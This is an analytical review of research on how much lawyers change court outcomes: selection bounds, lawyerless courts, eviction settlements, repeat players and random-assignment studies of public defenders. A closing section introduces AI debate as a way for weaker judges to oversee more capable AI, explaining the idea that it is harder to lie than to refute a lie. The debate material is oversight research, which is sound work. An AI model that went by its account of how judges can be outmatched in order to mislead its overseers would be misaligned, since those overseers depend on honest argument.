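*The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur, 2010) combined 12 studies of 72,337 cases that American courts or tribunals decided after a hearing. The cases included evictions, asylum requests, welfare and disability benefits, tax appeals and small claims. People with lawyers did better in every study. Their odds of winning were 19% higher than those of people without lawyers in the study with the smallest gap, and almost 14 times as high in the study with the largest.

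Some later writers give the range as 17% to 1,380% "more likely" to win, which overstates the top of the range. If 20% of people without lawyers win, their odds are 0.25 (20% divided by 80%). Multiplying that by 13.79, the largest ratio in the collection, gives odds of about 3.4, or a 78% chance of winning, roughly four times the original chance.

Sandefur's average ratio for ordinary trial courts is 6.5, but it mostly describes asylum, because she gave larger studies more weight and asylum requests make up about nine-tenths of all the cases. The only randomized trial in the collection, from Manhattan's housing court, found a ratio of about 4.4 for keeping the apartment. This is good evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole gap in that court, but it doesn't show how much selection there was in the other 11 studies.

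Sandefur's *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015) covers 17 studies and about 18,000 cases. It can't include either of the two largest asylum samples, because each has more cases than that. The paper deals with selection by bounding, which gives the range of effects consistent with the case files instead of a single estimate.

The simplest form of bounding finds the lowest and highest effects that the data allow. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have lawyers and 120 of them win (60%), while 240 of the 800 without lawyers win (30%). The raw gap is 30 percentage points, but the true effect is the difference between the win rate if all 1,000 had lawyers and the win rate if none did. If all had lawyers, the 120 known winners would still win, along with anywhere from none to all of the other 800, so the win rate would be between 12% and 92%. If none had lawyers, the 240 known winners would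 still win, along with up to 200 others, so the rate would be between 24% and 44%. The effect of lawyers therefore lies between a loss of 32 percentage points and a gain of 68.

Without further assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide. Assumptions about lawyers and their clients can narrow it:

| Assumption | Possible effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| None | −32 to +68 points |
| A lawyer never turns a win into a loss | 0 to +68 points |
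| The same, and people with lawyers had better prospects to begin with | 0 to +30 points |
| The same, but people with lawyers had worse prospects to begin with | +30 to +68 points |

The last two rows show why it matters whether lawyers pick strong or weak cases. The raw gap is an upper limit on their effect if they pick strong cases and a lower limit if they pick weak ones. If several studies measure the same effect, combining them can narrow the range further, because the effect must lie where their ranges overlap.

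In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system than knowing the law*, Sandefur describes lawyers' impact as "potentially very large". "Potentially" matters because the top of such a range is the largest effect consistent with the files rather than a best guess.

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) avoids most of the selection problem by pooling only five studies, four of them randomized trials and the fifth a study of the staggered introduction of better-funded lawyers for parents in Washington. The average effect on success in court is 0.278 standard deviations (p = 0.051), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.56. By a common conversion, the average effect would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 61%, and an effect at the top of the interval would raise it to 71%. The average effect corresponds to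 an odds ratio of about 1.6, far below Sandefur's average of 6.5.

Selection probably accounts for some of that difference. The kinds of cases also differ, and in the two Massachusetts eviction trials the comparison group had already received limited help, which makes the effect of lawyers look smaller. WSIPP's average is also hard to interpret because it combines evictions, juvenile delinquency and foster care, and in foster care it is not obvious which result counts as a success. The pooled trials support a moderate average benefit, but that average is a poor guide to any particular court.

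### Procedure and relationships

Sandefur distinguishes substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the law and legal procedure, from relational expertise, which is skill in working with the people involved. Relational expertise includes knowing which clerk can fix a problem and what a particular judge expects. She finds that knowledge of legal doctrine explains surprisingly little of lawyers' advantage. Lawyers make the most difference when they handle procedures that are simple to them but not to their clients, and when their presence leads a court to follow its own rules.

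She told the University of Illinois that busy eviction and immigration courts often become "lawless", meaning that they stop following their own procedures and rules of evidence. When a lawyer appears for the individual, everyone has to consider that this case might be different. Sida Liu, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2016, adds that judges come to trust lawyers they see often, and that this trust can extend to a client whom the court might otherwise regard as a delinquent or a malingerer.

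Sandefur inferred the role of expertise, which the studies did not measure directly, from how the gap between people with and without lawyers varied across kinds of cases and courts. In the 2010 article, for example, she measured complexity using a 1995 survey in which Chicago lawyers rated how hard it would be for an educated layperson to understand the documents in their field. In welfare hearings, which rated below average for complexity, the odds of winning were about 40% higher for people with lawyers than for people without. In fields of average complexity, they were 6.5 times as high in trial courts and 7.6 times as high in tribunals and small claims courts, which were supposed to be easier for people without lawyers.

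This evidence is thin. Only two studies covered welfare hearings, and the figure of 7.6 is based on about 600 cases. The complexity score used for special education hearings was the score for personal litigation in general. None of the 12 studies covered a field that lawyers consider highly complex. Welfare hearings also differ from asylum cases in their clients, opponents and stakes, and legal aid offices may choose clients differently for each.

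The two articles also appear to disagree. In 2010 the gap was larger in more complex fields, but Liu reports that in 2015 substantive expertise mattered most in the least complex ones. Both could be true if the gap is small where people can manage alone, large where they can't handle ordinary paperwork, and smaller again where the law is difficult and clients are experienced. However, this explanation was made to fit findings that were already known, and the 2010 studies can't be used to test its last part.

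If procedure is the main obstacle, trained advocates who aren't lawyers should do nearly as well as lawyers. Sandefur found that lawyers got better results than these advocates on average, but by a much smaller margin than they did over people without representation. This fits her explanation, but it also fits selection, since people organized enough to find an advocate may be more likely to win even without one.

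Evidence from other studies is mixed. In Memphis, lawyers from other fields did almost as well as eviction specialists, which suggests that detailed knowledge of housing law was not essential. Judges in Kansas City had earlier neglected the lease rule, which fits the idea of a lawless court. But lawyers made no discernible difference in the juvenile court called Gotham, where judges discouraged formal objections. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, a good relationship with the judge may have made lawyers less willing to object. Relational expertise is therefore most likely to help when lawyers are willing to invoke the rules and judges are willing to enforce them.

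### What judges do for people without lawyers

A judge could explain the procedure, ask questions to bring out the facts, and apply the rules without waiting for a lawyer to insist. This approach is called active judging. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the judicial ethics rules of 29 American jurisdictions allow judges to make reasonable accommodations for people without lawyers. Another 11 encourage such accommodations, and 11 don't mention them.

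Carpenter and colleagues spent about 200 hours in court and took verbatim notes on 357 hearings in which at least one party had no lawyer. The hearings concerned protection orders against abuse or stalking. The researchers watched 11 judges in three places, under the pseudonyms Centerville, Townville and Plainville, and interviewed four of the judges. Centerville's ethics rules encouraged judges to help, and its judges received regular training in this. Plainville's judges had neither training nor statewide guidance. Carpenter and colleagues expected Centerville's judges to help more, but found no meaningful difference.

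Most explanations came in a short speech at the start of the day, and people who arrived late missed it. The judges used terms such as "prima facie case" and "factual predicate" without defining them. They most often refused to answer questions, with replies such as "I can't be your attorney, buddy." One judge ridiculed a jailed man who didn't know what "oppose" meant in a legal setting.

The judges, however, controlled the testimony closely and asked many leading questions, based largely on the petition that starts the case. The petition was a standard form with check boxes and definitions, and most petitioners had help from a domestic violence agency. Defendants had no equivalent form or service. After taking the petitioner through her allegations, a judge would typically ask the defendant something like, "Anything you want to tell me?" Court records would show both sides in many of these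 cases as unrepresented, although only one had received help.

In one hearing, a father complained that the mother wasn't bringing their son to visits as a court order required. She replied that she didn't have to if he didn't text her first. He said the texts were on his phone. The judge would not take the time to look at them, and denied his request even after the mother admitted that he did text on some days. The father had contested a false or incomplete claim and brought evidence, but the adversarial safeguard still failed because the judge wouldn't look at it.

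In contest models, a judge's own investigation can guarantee the weaker side a minimum chance of winning, but only if the investigation is independent of the stronger side. A judge who takes her questions from one party's form may strengthen that party's advantage.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the judges behaved this way because they were unsure how much help they could give without appearing biased, they had crowded schedules, and only petitioners arrived with well-prepared cases. In interviews, the judges described themselves as fair and willing to explain, so a survey of judges would have given a misleading picture of their courts.

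The study covered only 11 judges, and its findings are mainly patterns and examples rather than counts. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how often the judges missed something important, because they didn't know the underlying facts. A judge who refuses to explain a term may still reach the right result. Carpenter and colleagues didn't observe eviction or debt courts, but they argue that those courts probably offer no more help, because protection-order courts have received more training and money for reform.

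Their results show that allowing judges to help isn't enough to make them do it, not that active judging fails when judges practice it. Steinberg, a co-author, has proposed making such help a duty, as in Social Security disability hearings, where judges must develop the facts. Under her plan, courts would also deliver the papers, raise possible legal claims and draft the orders. Her *Informal, Inquisitorial, and Accurate* draws on nearly 300 observed hearings in a housing court that takes a problem-solving approach to bad conditions. It examines whether a judge-led procedure can reach accurate results when most parties have no lawyer, and its title suggests a more favorable view of that approach.

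### Agreements made in the hallway

Many eviction cases involve hardly any judging. *How Civil Probation is Rewriting Eviction Law*, by Summers, describes Boston's eviction court, where staff call the roll and promptly send landlords and tenants out to negotiate. More than 95% of the tenants have no lawyer, and the landlords' lawyers arrive with agreements already drafted. According to Summers's *Civil Probation* (2023), researchers generally agree that these lawyers press tenants to sign and that judges approve the agreements with little scrutiny.

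In *Settlements of Adhesion*, Summers (2026) studied how the parties in one jurisdiction reach these agreements. A contract of adhesion is a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. According to the abstract in the University of Chicago Law Review, she observed the hallways, conducted dozens of interviews, and found that tenants without lawyers had no meaningful influence over the terms. She concludes that the agreements bear little relation to the law because one side alone sets the terms.

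Economic models of settlement usually predict that a tenant who would probably win at trial will refuse a bad offer, and that the landlord will then improve it. But she has to know that she has a defense and be willing to take it to a judge. A tenant who doesn't know that broken heating can reduce her rent will bargain as if she owed the full amount. Even if she knows, she may expect the judge to ignore the defense.

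A researcher who observes negotiations can see who chose the terms, but needs evidence about the merits of the case to judge what the terms should have been. For example, a tenant who owes all the rent and signs the landlord's agreement may have received exactly what the law provides.

### Comparing results with the merits

In *The Limits of Good Law* (2020), Summers made that comparison for one defense, the warranty of habitability. Under this rule, a tenant's duty to pay rent depends on the landlord keeping the home in good repair. If the landlord doesn't, the tenant is entitled to an abatement, a reduction in the rent she owes. Summers audited more than 1,200 New York City files from 2016, all nonpayment cases in which the tenant came to court.

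She used two samples. The first represented all such cases, and she identified valid claims from evidence of disrepair in the home. For the second, she matched court files to city inspection records and selected cases where the apartment had an open "hazardous" violation (such as a defective carbon monoxide detector) or "immediately hazardous" violation (such as a lack of heat) when the landlord sued. The second sample gives stronger evidence because a city inspector had recorded the problem before the case began, so the record didn't depend on what the tenant or a lawyer later argued.

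| Group or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tenants with valid repair claims who received a rent reduction | Under 2% |
| Tenants in homes with open hazardous violations who received one | 7% |
| Tenants with a valid claim and a lawyer who received none | At least 70% |
| Cases in which agreed repairs were still outstanding at a later appearance, according to the tenant | 72% of cases with a later settlement |

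Summers found that tenants with valid claims were no more likely than tenants without them to get extra time to pay or to avoid a judgment giving the landlord the right to the home, so they do not seem to have traded their claims for either benefit. In New York, a settlement with such a judgment typically puts the eviction on hold while the tenant pays, but lets the landlord proceed without another hearing if the tenant misses the deadline. These results support Summers's later account of hallway agreements, because a valid claim should get a tenant better terms in a real negotiation.

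NLIHC's *Housing Quality Law Underenforced in New York City Housing Court* (2020), a summary by a national housing organization, reports that 27% of tenants with both a valid claim and a lawyer received a reduction. The overall rates were 7% and under 2%, so these tenants' odds were either about 5 times or at least 18 times as high, depending on which rate is the proper comparison. In a study of the kind Sandefur pooled, either ratio would look like a large benefit from having a lawyer. Yet nearly three-quarters of these tenants still didn't get the reduction the law appeared to entitle them to.

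One tenant in the South Bronx had a collapsed bathroom ceiling, mold, mice and serious leaks. The court ordered repairs in July 2016 and repeated the order many times over the following year, but the landlord ignored each one. Even though she had a lawyer, the tenant finally agreed to repay all the back rent with the repairs still undone. The court knew about the problem but did not make the landlord comply.

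Summers's figures depend on how she defined a valid claim. Evidence of disrepair doesn't establish how large the reduction should be, and a landlord might have an answer, such as that the tenant refused to let workers in. But some tenants had probably never reported bad conditions, so the audit may also have missed valid claims. A valid claim may not cover the whole debt, either. A tenant who owes $4,000 and deserves a $500 reduction still owes $3,500, and may properly lose her home if she can't pay it. The audit therefore shows that courts frequently ignored valid claims, but not that they should have let all these tenants stay. Lawyers also weren't assigned at random, so the figures for tenants with lawyers may reflect which tenants got them as well as what the lawyers did.

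*The Implied Warranty of Habitability Lives* (Franzese, Gorin and Guzik, 2016) found that only 80 tenants raised the repair defense in more than 40,000 eviction cases in Essex County, New Jersey, in 2014, or fewer than one in 500. That rate seems far too low for a county with many badly maintained apartments, but without evidence about the merits of the other cases, we can't tell how many of those tenants could have used the defense.

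Researchers auditing debt cases can check whether the plaintiff filed the contract and account records, and so whether the court entered a judgment without the required proof. But a judgment entered without that proof may still have named the right person and amount.

### Why more wins can mean more mistakes

A lawyer who helps a tenant win may have corrected a mistake or caused one. Suppose 40 of 100 tenants have a valid defense and should win, and the other 60 should lose:

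| Situation | Tenants with a valid defense who win | Tenants without one who win | Total wins | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawyers | 10 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| Lawyers help those with valid defenses | 30 | 5 | 35 | 85 |
| Lawyers help those without valid defenses | 10 | 25 | 35 | 45 |

In both situations with lawyers, tenants win 20 more cases. A randomized trial that counted wins would report the same 20-point effect, although the share of correct results rises by 20 points in one and falls by 20 in the other. If $c$ is the number of mistakes that lawyers correct and $n$ the number of new mistakes they cause, and lawyers never make a tenant lose a case she would have won alone, then

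$$\text{change in wins} = c + n \qquad \text{change in correct results} = c - n$$

A lottery lets researchers estimate how much lawyers change case outcomes, but it doesn't show whether those outcomes are right. Sandefur describes her 2010 review as "agnostic" on whether lawyers make decisions more accurate or more just. She thinks they probably do, because lawyers can uncover good claims that clients present badly and can advise people with no legal claim to look for a solution elsewhere. This is plausible, but the studies she pooled can't confirm it.

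*Lawyerless Law Development* (Shanahan, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that trial courts where people lack lawyers seldom produce written opinions and that appeals from them are very rare. As a result, higher courts seldom check these decisions, and researchers often can't tell from the file why a judge ruled as she did.

A trial could test whether lawyers make results more accurate by assigning them by lottery and auditing the cases. Before anyone received a lawyer, reviewers who didn't know the lottery's result would sort the cases by merit, using evidence from outside the lawsuit such as inspection records and bank payments. Researchers would then compare outcomes for tenants with and without lawyers, separately for those who had valid defenses and those who didn't. If lawyers mainly corrected mistakes, they would mostly help tenants with valid defenses. The trial would have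 to be large enough to detect an effect in each group. It would also have to measure money, time and repairs, since many eviction cases end in a compromise that isn't simply right or wrong.

### Delay and leverage

Landlords and other critics of these programs can argue that many of the gains lawyers win for tenants come at the expense of landlords with valid claims. Sandefur's own example supports part of this argument. She imagines a tenant who hasn't paid the rent, has no repair problem and received a proper notice. The tenant would probably lose at trial with or without a lawyer. A lawyer could still file an answer that gives the tenant a few more weeks, negotiate a settlement, or arrange for the tenant to leave without a judgment on their record.

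The delay can cost the landlord more than the tenant's defense is worth. In New York City, having a lawyer lengthened cases by 85 days. At a rent of $1,000 a month, the landlord would lose about $2,800 if the tenant never paid for those days. A $500 reduction for broken heating would be worth less than a fifth of that to the hypothetical tenant. A landlord might reasonably waive a debt the tenant owes just to end the case. Jury demands in the Massachusetts District Court study put similar pressure on landlords, whether or not the tenant had a good defense.

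This objection is strongest when a lawyer only gains the tenant more time, as mostly happened in Memphis after rental assistance ended. It is weaker for the earlier period, when the assistance program was paying tenants' back rent, because avoiding an eviction by paying the debt is not a mistake, even if the landlord's claim was valid when he filed it.

Some delay is proper. The law gives tenants a right to notice, to time to respond and to a hearing where the landlord must prove his claim. If a tenant without a lawyer loses her home in three weeks because nobody enforced those rights, three weeks is the wrong baseline for measuring a lawyer's delay. But a lawyer can also use those rights only to raise the landlord's costs, and the length of a case alone doesn't show whether the delay was proper.

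Researchers could use Summers's method of matching court files to inspection records to compare how much extra time lawyers win for tenants in homes with and without hazardous violations. Similar gains for both groups would suggest that lawyers were using leverage unrelated to repairs. Larger gains for tenants with violations would suggest that lawyers were trading valid repair claims for time. In that case, counting only rent reductions would understate how often lawyers brought the result closer to what the merits supported.

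## When both sides have lawyers of unequal skill or means

Even with a lawyer, a tenant may face a landlord who has far more money to spend and whose lawyer may have handled thousands of evictions. Most experiments compare having a lawyer with having no lawyer or limited help, so they can't measure how much these differences in money and experience matter. Researchers know more about the effects of such differences in criminal cases, because some courts assign lawyers to poor defendants almost at random.

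### Why repeat players have an edge

The theory that repeat players have an advantage comes from Marc Galanter's 1974 essay on why the "haves" come out ahead. Galanter explained in *Afterword* that he started from the parties to a lawsuit instead of legal rules or institutions. He distinguished "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, from repeat players. One-shotters usually have less money. Repeat players also learn from each case, choose which ones to settle, and can influence the rules that courts apply to later cases.

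Suppose a landlord charges a $50 late fee of doubtful legality in 1,000 leases, and one tenant challenges it. Losing an appeal would cost him $50,000 each time he would have charged the fee on every lease. He can offer her $2,000 to drop the case, and she has little reason to refuse, because a precedent is worth almost nothing to her. A study that counted wins would record this as a good result for the tenant. But if landlords pay to settle every strong challenge, appeals courts hear only the weak ones, and landlords can keep charging the fee.

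A tenants' association might refuse the $2,000 because a ruling would benefit its other members. According to *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary on the British legal-information site Advicenow, Galanter asked whether the have-nots could achieve reform through such coordinated action.

*Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, calls the essay "perhaps the most visible, widely cited, and influential" article in its field. A reappraisal, *A Classic at 25*, contends that doing well in court has relatively little to do with the power of the haves. For instance, a landlord who can refuse to renew a lease may never need to sue. If that is right, giving landlords and tenants equally good lawyers would leave much of the inequality between them in place.

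### Who wins on appeal

Wheeler and colleagues (1987) tested the theory in state supreme courts, and Songer and Sheehan (1992) tested it in the federal appeals courts. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reports that in this line of research, governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. In published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988, repeat players with strong organizations were much more likely to win than one-shotters with fewer resources, even after statistical adjustments.

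These win rates don't measure how much better the stronger side argued, because strong parties may bring stronger cases. Suppose a government agency and a group of individuals each lose 100 trials. In each set, 20 cases have a 50% chance of winning on appeal and 80 have a 10% chance. The agency appeals only the 20 good cases and wins 10 of them, a rate of 50%. The individuals appeal all 100 and win 18. The agency's rate is 32 percentage points higher, although its lawyers argue no better.

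Settlement can hide a stronger party's advantage in the same data. If a weaker party expects to lose and settles on bad terms, the case never reaches an appeals court, so the cases that get there are more evenly matched.

Galanter would count the agency's choice of cases as part of its advantage, so adjusting for the strength of each case removes some of what his theory is meant to explain. For an adversarial safeguard, though, it matters whether a party wins by bringing only good cases or by arguing bad ones better, because only the second harms accuracy.

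### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Since April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia has kept a log of poor defendants charged with murder and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office. Judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), used this rotation to compare 480 defendants whom the clerk first assigned to a public defender with 2,677 others charged between 1994 and 2005.

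The public defenders worked in teams of two lawyers, with investigators and specialists in evidence that could reduce a sentence. They earned salaries and had their own budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for that money and received a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial. In federal cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, defense lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long preparing for trial would have earned less than $5 an hour.

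Many defendants changed lawyers because of a conflict of interest or because they hired their own. By the formal arraignment, 59% of those first assigned to a public defender had one, compared with 15.5% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore estimated the effect of actually having a public defender, much as researchers do in trials where some people don't take up the help they're offered.

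| Outcome | First assigned a private lawyer | First assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21.3 points |

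In relative terms, public defenders lowered murder convictions by 19% and life sentences by 62%. The evidence for the drop in murder convictions is weaker. Without adjustment for defendants' backgrounds and charges, the estimated drop is only 5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With adjustment, it is 11 points, but this is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The drop in life sentences is about the same with or without adjustment, remains significant after the correction, and also appears when Anderson and Heaton compare defendants charged in the same case.

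Public defenders did not noticeably change whether a client was convicted of any charge. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders more often persuaded clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge, while clients of appointed lawyers went to trial, lost about as often overall and received harsher sentences. The flat fee gave appointed lawyers little reason to prepare, and trial pay of up to $400 a day gave them some reason to go to trial. These results may reflect badly designed pay as well as a shortage of money. Anderson had worked in a different unit of the same defender organization, but the rotation left him little room to influence the main comparison.

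A conventional regression on the same defendants finds no drop in murder convictions and a drop of less than 5 points in life sentences. Selection after the initial assignment hid most of the public defenders' effect. In eviction studies, people more often suspect that selection makes lawyers' effect look larger than it is.

Anderson and Heaton didn't assess who deserved a life sentence. But if the law prescribes one correct result for each defendant, whether someone deserves life can't depend on their lawyer. A 16-point difference therefore means that the error rates under the two kinds of lawyer add up to at least 16%. The difference alone doesn't show how many of those errors were undeserved life sentences and how many were undeserved leniency.

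### Better and worse lawyers in the same system

*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared lawyers in the public defender's office of Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office began assigning felony cases at random after a critical outside review, which followed a lawsuit by a man sentenced to death after an inexperienced lawyer from the office defended him. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases from 2003 to 2005.

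Of all defendants, 39% served time. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. A lawyer with ten years in the office reduced the average time behind bars by 17% compared with a lawyer in her first year. The rank of the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. A follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), found that adding the lawyer's identity to facts about the case and the defendant doubled the share of the variation in sentences that could be explained.

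*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026), a newer working paper, finds a smaller range. It covers 20,895 misdemeanor charges in Travis County (Austin), Texas, which assigns private lawyers from a rotating list. Mikdash and colleagues rated 180 of these lawyers by how often they got charges dismissed, and moved the ratings of those with few cases toward the average to limit the effect of luck. Replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the dismissal rate, which averaged 53%, by 6 percentage points.

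In Austin, the better lawyers had less experience, the opposite of the pattern in Las Vegas. This may be because experience matters most early in a career. The Las Vegas figure compares ten years with none, while the average Austin lawyer had practiced for 21 years. Successful lawyers may also leave appointed work, so those who remain for decades are not typical. Experience, law school and race together explained only 8% of the variation in quality among Austin lawyers. Résumés are therefore a poor measure of the capability gap between lawyers, and studies that rely on them could miss a large gap.

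Lawyers who did well for Black defendants in Austin were barely better than average for white defendants. Skill may therefore depend partly on the client and the kind of case, which a single ranking of lawyers would not show.

In two other studies where assignment was plausibly random, defendants fared better with public defenders than with appointed lawyers. Shem-Tov found in *Make or Buy?* that, among codefendants in San Francisco, having a public defender cut the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and sentence length by 10%. Iyengar estimated that public defenders reduced expected sentences in federal courts by 16%, about half the 31% reduction in average sentence length that Anderson and Heaton found in Philadelphia.

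### Why civil cases may differ

Criminal courts are easier to study because everyone in these samples had a lawyer and court records show how each case ended. Most civil cases settle, often on private terms, and it can be hard to tell who won. Abrams and Yoon give the example of a company that sues for $100 million and settles for $30 million, which either side might call a victory. Researchers also seldom find anything in civil courts like Philadelphia's rotation.

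A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff usually needs only to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In principle, the higher standard protects a defendant with a weak lawyer from some errors. But when the defendant faces a very long sentence, a lawyer who misjudges a plea offer can add decades to the client's time in prison. Percentages from murder cases therefore shouldn't be applied to evictions, though the more general finding that two qualified lawyers can get very different results from similar cases does apply.

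### When the stronger side gets a lawyer

Galanter's theory implies that a lawyer should help a one-shotter more than a repeat player, who already knows the system. Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark tested this in *Lawyers, Power, and Strategic Expertise* (2016) with 1,800 unemployment insurance cases. According to Steinberg's review for Jotwell, represented claimants won benefits at three times the rate of unrepresented claimants. Represented employers had no statistically significant advantage over unrepresented employers. Shanahan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the balance of power, arguing that representation helps a party most when it lacks other kinds of power.

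Employers may have gained little on average simply because many of their representatives never attended the hearing. Employers with full representation there nearly tripled their chances of winning. The balance-of-power explanation would be more convincing if it held among employers and claimants whose representatives all came to the hearing.

Selection could also explain much of the claimants' threefold difference, since nobody assigned representation at random. The randomized Massachusetts trial of unemployment appeals found no significant gain, though many people in the control group also had lawyers.

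Claimants whose lawyers presented evidence did worse than those whose lawyers withheld documents and told them to stay silent. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to "strategic expertise", which includes knowing what a judge will infer from an unusual show of effort. Another possibility is that lawyers held back when the employer's case was already failing.

### Philadelphia's landlord lawyers

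A landlord can also widen the gap by hiring a specialist. *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) analyzed 755,004 Philadelphia landlord-tenant cases filed from 1969 to 2022. In an average year since 1983, the ten busiest lawyers for landlords handled 82% of the cases in which a landlord had a lawyer, while the ten busiest landlords accounted for only 15% of filings. The main repeat players in this court are therefore lawyers, and a landlord with one building can hire a lawyer who has handled thousands of other cases.

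Court records name a lawyer on each side in only 26,259 cases, about 3.5% of residential filings. The ten busiest lawyers for tenants handled 59% of these cases, and the ten busiest for landlords handled 72%. In 58% of the cases, the same two lawyers had met in another case within the past year. Cases had fewer defaults, more agreements and slightly more eviction orders served on tenants when the lawyers had met more often. Lawyers who know each other may find it easier to reach a good deal, or the tenant's lawyer may be less willing to fight, as some suspected in the Massachusetts Housing Court.

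To isolate the effect of a specialist, Papamichalis and Ruane compared cases brought by the same landlord at the same property. They counted a lawyer as a specialist if she was among the busiest tenth of landlords' lawyers in the previous year. With a specialist:

- judgments by agreement, which are settlements that the court enters as judgments, were 4.7 percentage points less common;
- fees and costs made up a share of the total award that was 1.3 points smaller;
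- agreements were 8.3 points less likely to contain terms that trigger a lockout;
- default judgments showed no stable change.

These results don't fit a simple version of the theory, which would predict uniformly harsher results. One reason may be that lawyers reuse standard forms. Papamichalis and Ruane found that a lawyer's identity explained 17% of the variation in how strict agreements were, but only 0.2% once they accounted for the form. A landlord who changes lawyers may get different terms simply because the new lawyer uses a different form.

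The comparison is observational, and landlords might hire specialists because they have changed their business strategy. Their filing patterns were already shifting before they switched to specialists, which supports that concern. Most tenants in these cases also had no lawyer, so the results mainly describe what happens when a wide gap grows. A better lawyer for the landlord can hardly increase defaults among tenants who weren't going to respond anyway.

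### Does the advantage level off?

In contest models, the stronger side's advantage keeps growing as the gap in skill or means widens, while in disclosure models it reaches a limit. The table converts the main results into approximate odds ratios for the better result. The figures for Austin and Las Vegas are based on the assumption that the difference between good and bad lawyers is centered on the average result.

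| Comparison | Better result | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, 90th vs. 10th percentile lawyer | Charge dismissed | 1.3 |
| Las Vegas, 90th vs. 10th percentile lawyer | No time behind bars | 1.8 |
| Philadelphia, public defender vs. appointed lawyer | No murder conviction | 1.6 |
| Philadelphia, public defender vs. appointed lawyer | No life sentence | 3.2 |
| Memphis, lawyer vs. almost no help | No eviction judgment | 2.5 |

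The differences between lawyers are mostly smaller than the difference that having a lawyer made in Memphis. This would fit a pattern in which each improvement in quality helps less than the last, but the rows come from different courts and count different results, so they aren't points on a single curve. The ratio for life sentences is the largest in the table, even though every defendant had a lawyer.

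That result is the best evidence that a party can keep gaining after it has basic representation. There is a hint of the same thing in Austin, where clients of lawyers rated more than 1.5 standard deviations above average went to jail markedly less often than other lawyers' clients. But Mikdash and colleagues rated lawyers by their results, so they can't show how results respond to a given increase in skill or effort. The Las Vegas figure for ten years of experience is ten times the yearly figure that Anderson and Heaton derive from the same study, so steady growth appears to have been assumed rather than tested.

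Other findings suggest a limit to how much lawyers affect outcomes. Employers gained little on average from representation, and specialist landlords' lawyers didn't increase defaults. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, tenants offered full representation received about seven times as much lawyer time as the control group but kept their homes no more often. In Philadelphia's murder cases, about 80% of defendants were convicted of some charge whichever kind of lawyer they first got, perhaps because the evidence left little to dispute on that point. Each of these findings has another possible explanation, such as absent representatives in the employers' cases or a small sample in the Housing Court.

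The sevenfold difference is also the largest gap in lawyer time that any of these studies measured. The gap between a specialist lawyer and a tenant with no legal training is surely greater, but nobody has measured it. Anderson and Heaton had no figures for the public defenders' spending per case, so even their large effect can be interpreted in very different ways. The contest formula implies that a hundredfold gap in work would multiply the odds of avoiding a life sentence by about 10 if the defender teams did ten times as much work as appointed lawyers, and by more than 100 if they did only three times as much.

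## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge more capable AI

With AI models, researchers can come closer to rerunning a case with one advocate made far more capable than the other, which can't be done with lawyers. Models vary widely in ability and will usually argue either side on request. Researchers can also choose questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. Most of this work tests a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable person or model decides between them.

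### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI on questions whose answers are too hard for people to check. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the best way to win.

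Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. The judge can't count them. Bob asks Alice for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can settle the dispute by following one line of argument and checking that number. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, ideal debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle far harder problems than the judge could by checking one system's answer. They present this as an analogy and leave open whether debate works with real people and models.

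Their only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed a few pixels to a simple image classifier, each trying to convince it that the picture showed a different digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. In disclosure models, competition brings out the facts under the same condition.

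In AI debate, the debaters are normally equally capable because each system trains against a copy of itself. The method's designers worry about the capability gap between the debaters and the judge. In eviction and debt cases, the gap is between the two parties, so success in ordinary debate experiments doesn't show that having two sides argue is an effective safeguard when one side is badly outmatched.

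### The first large experiments

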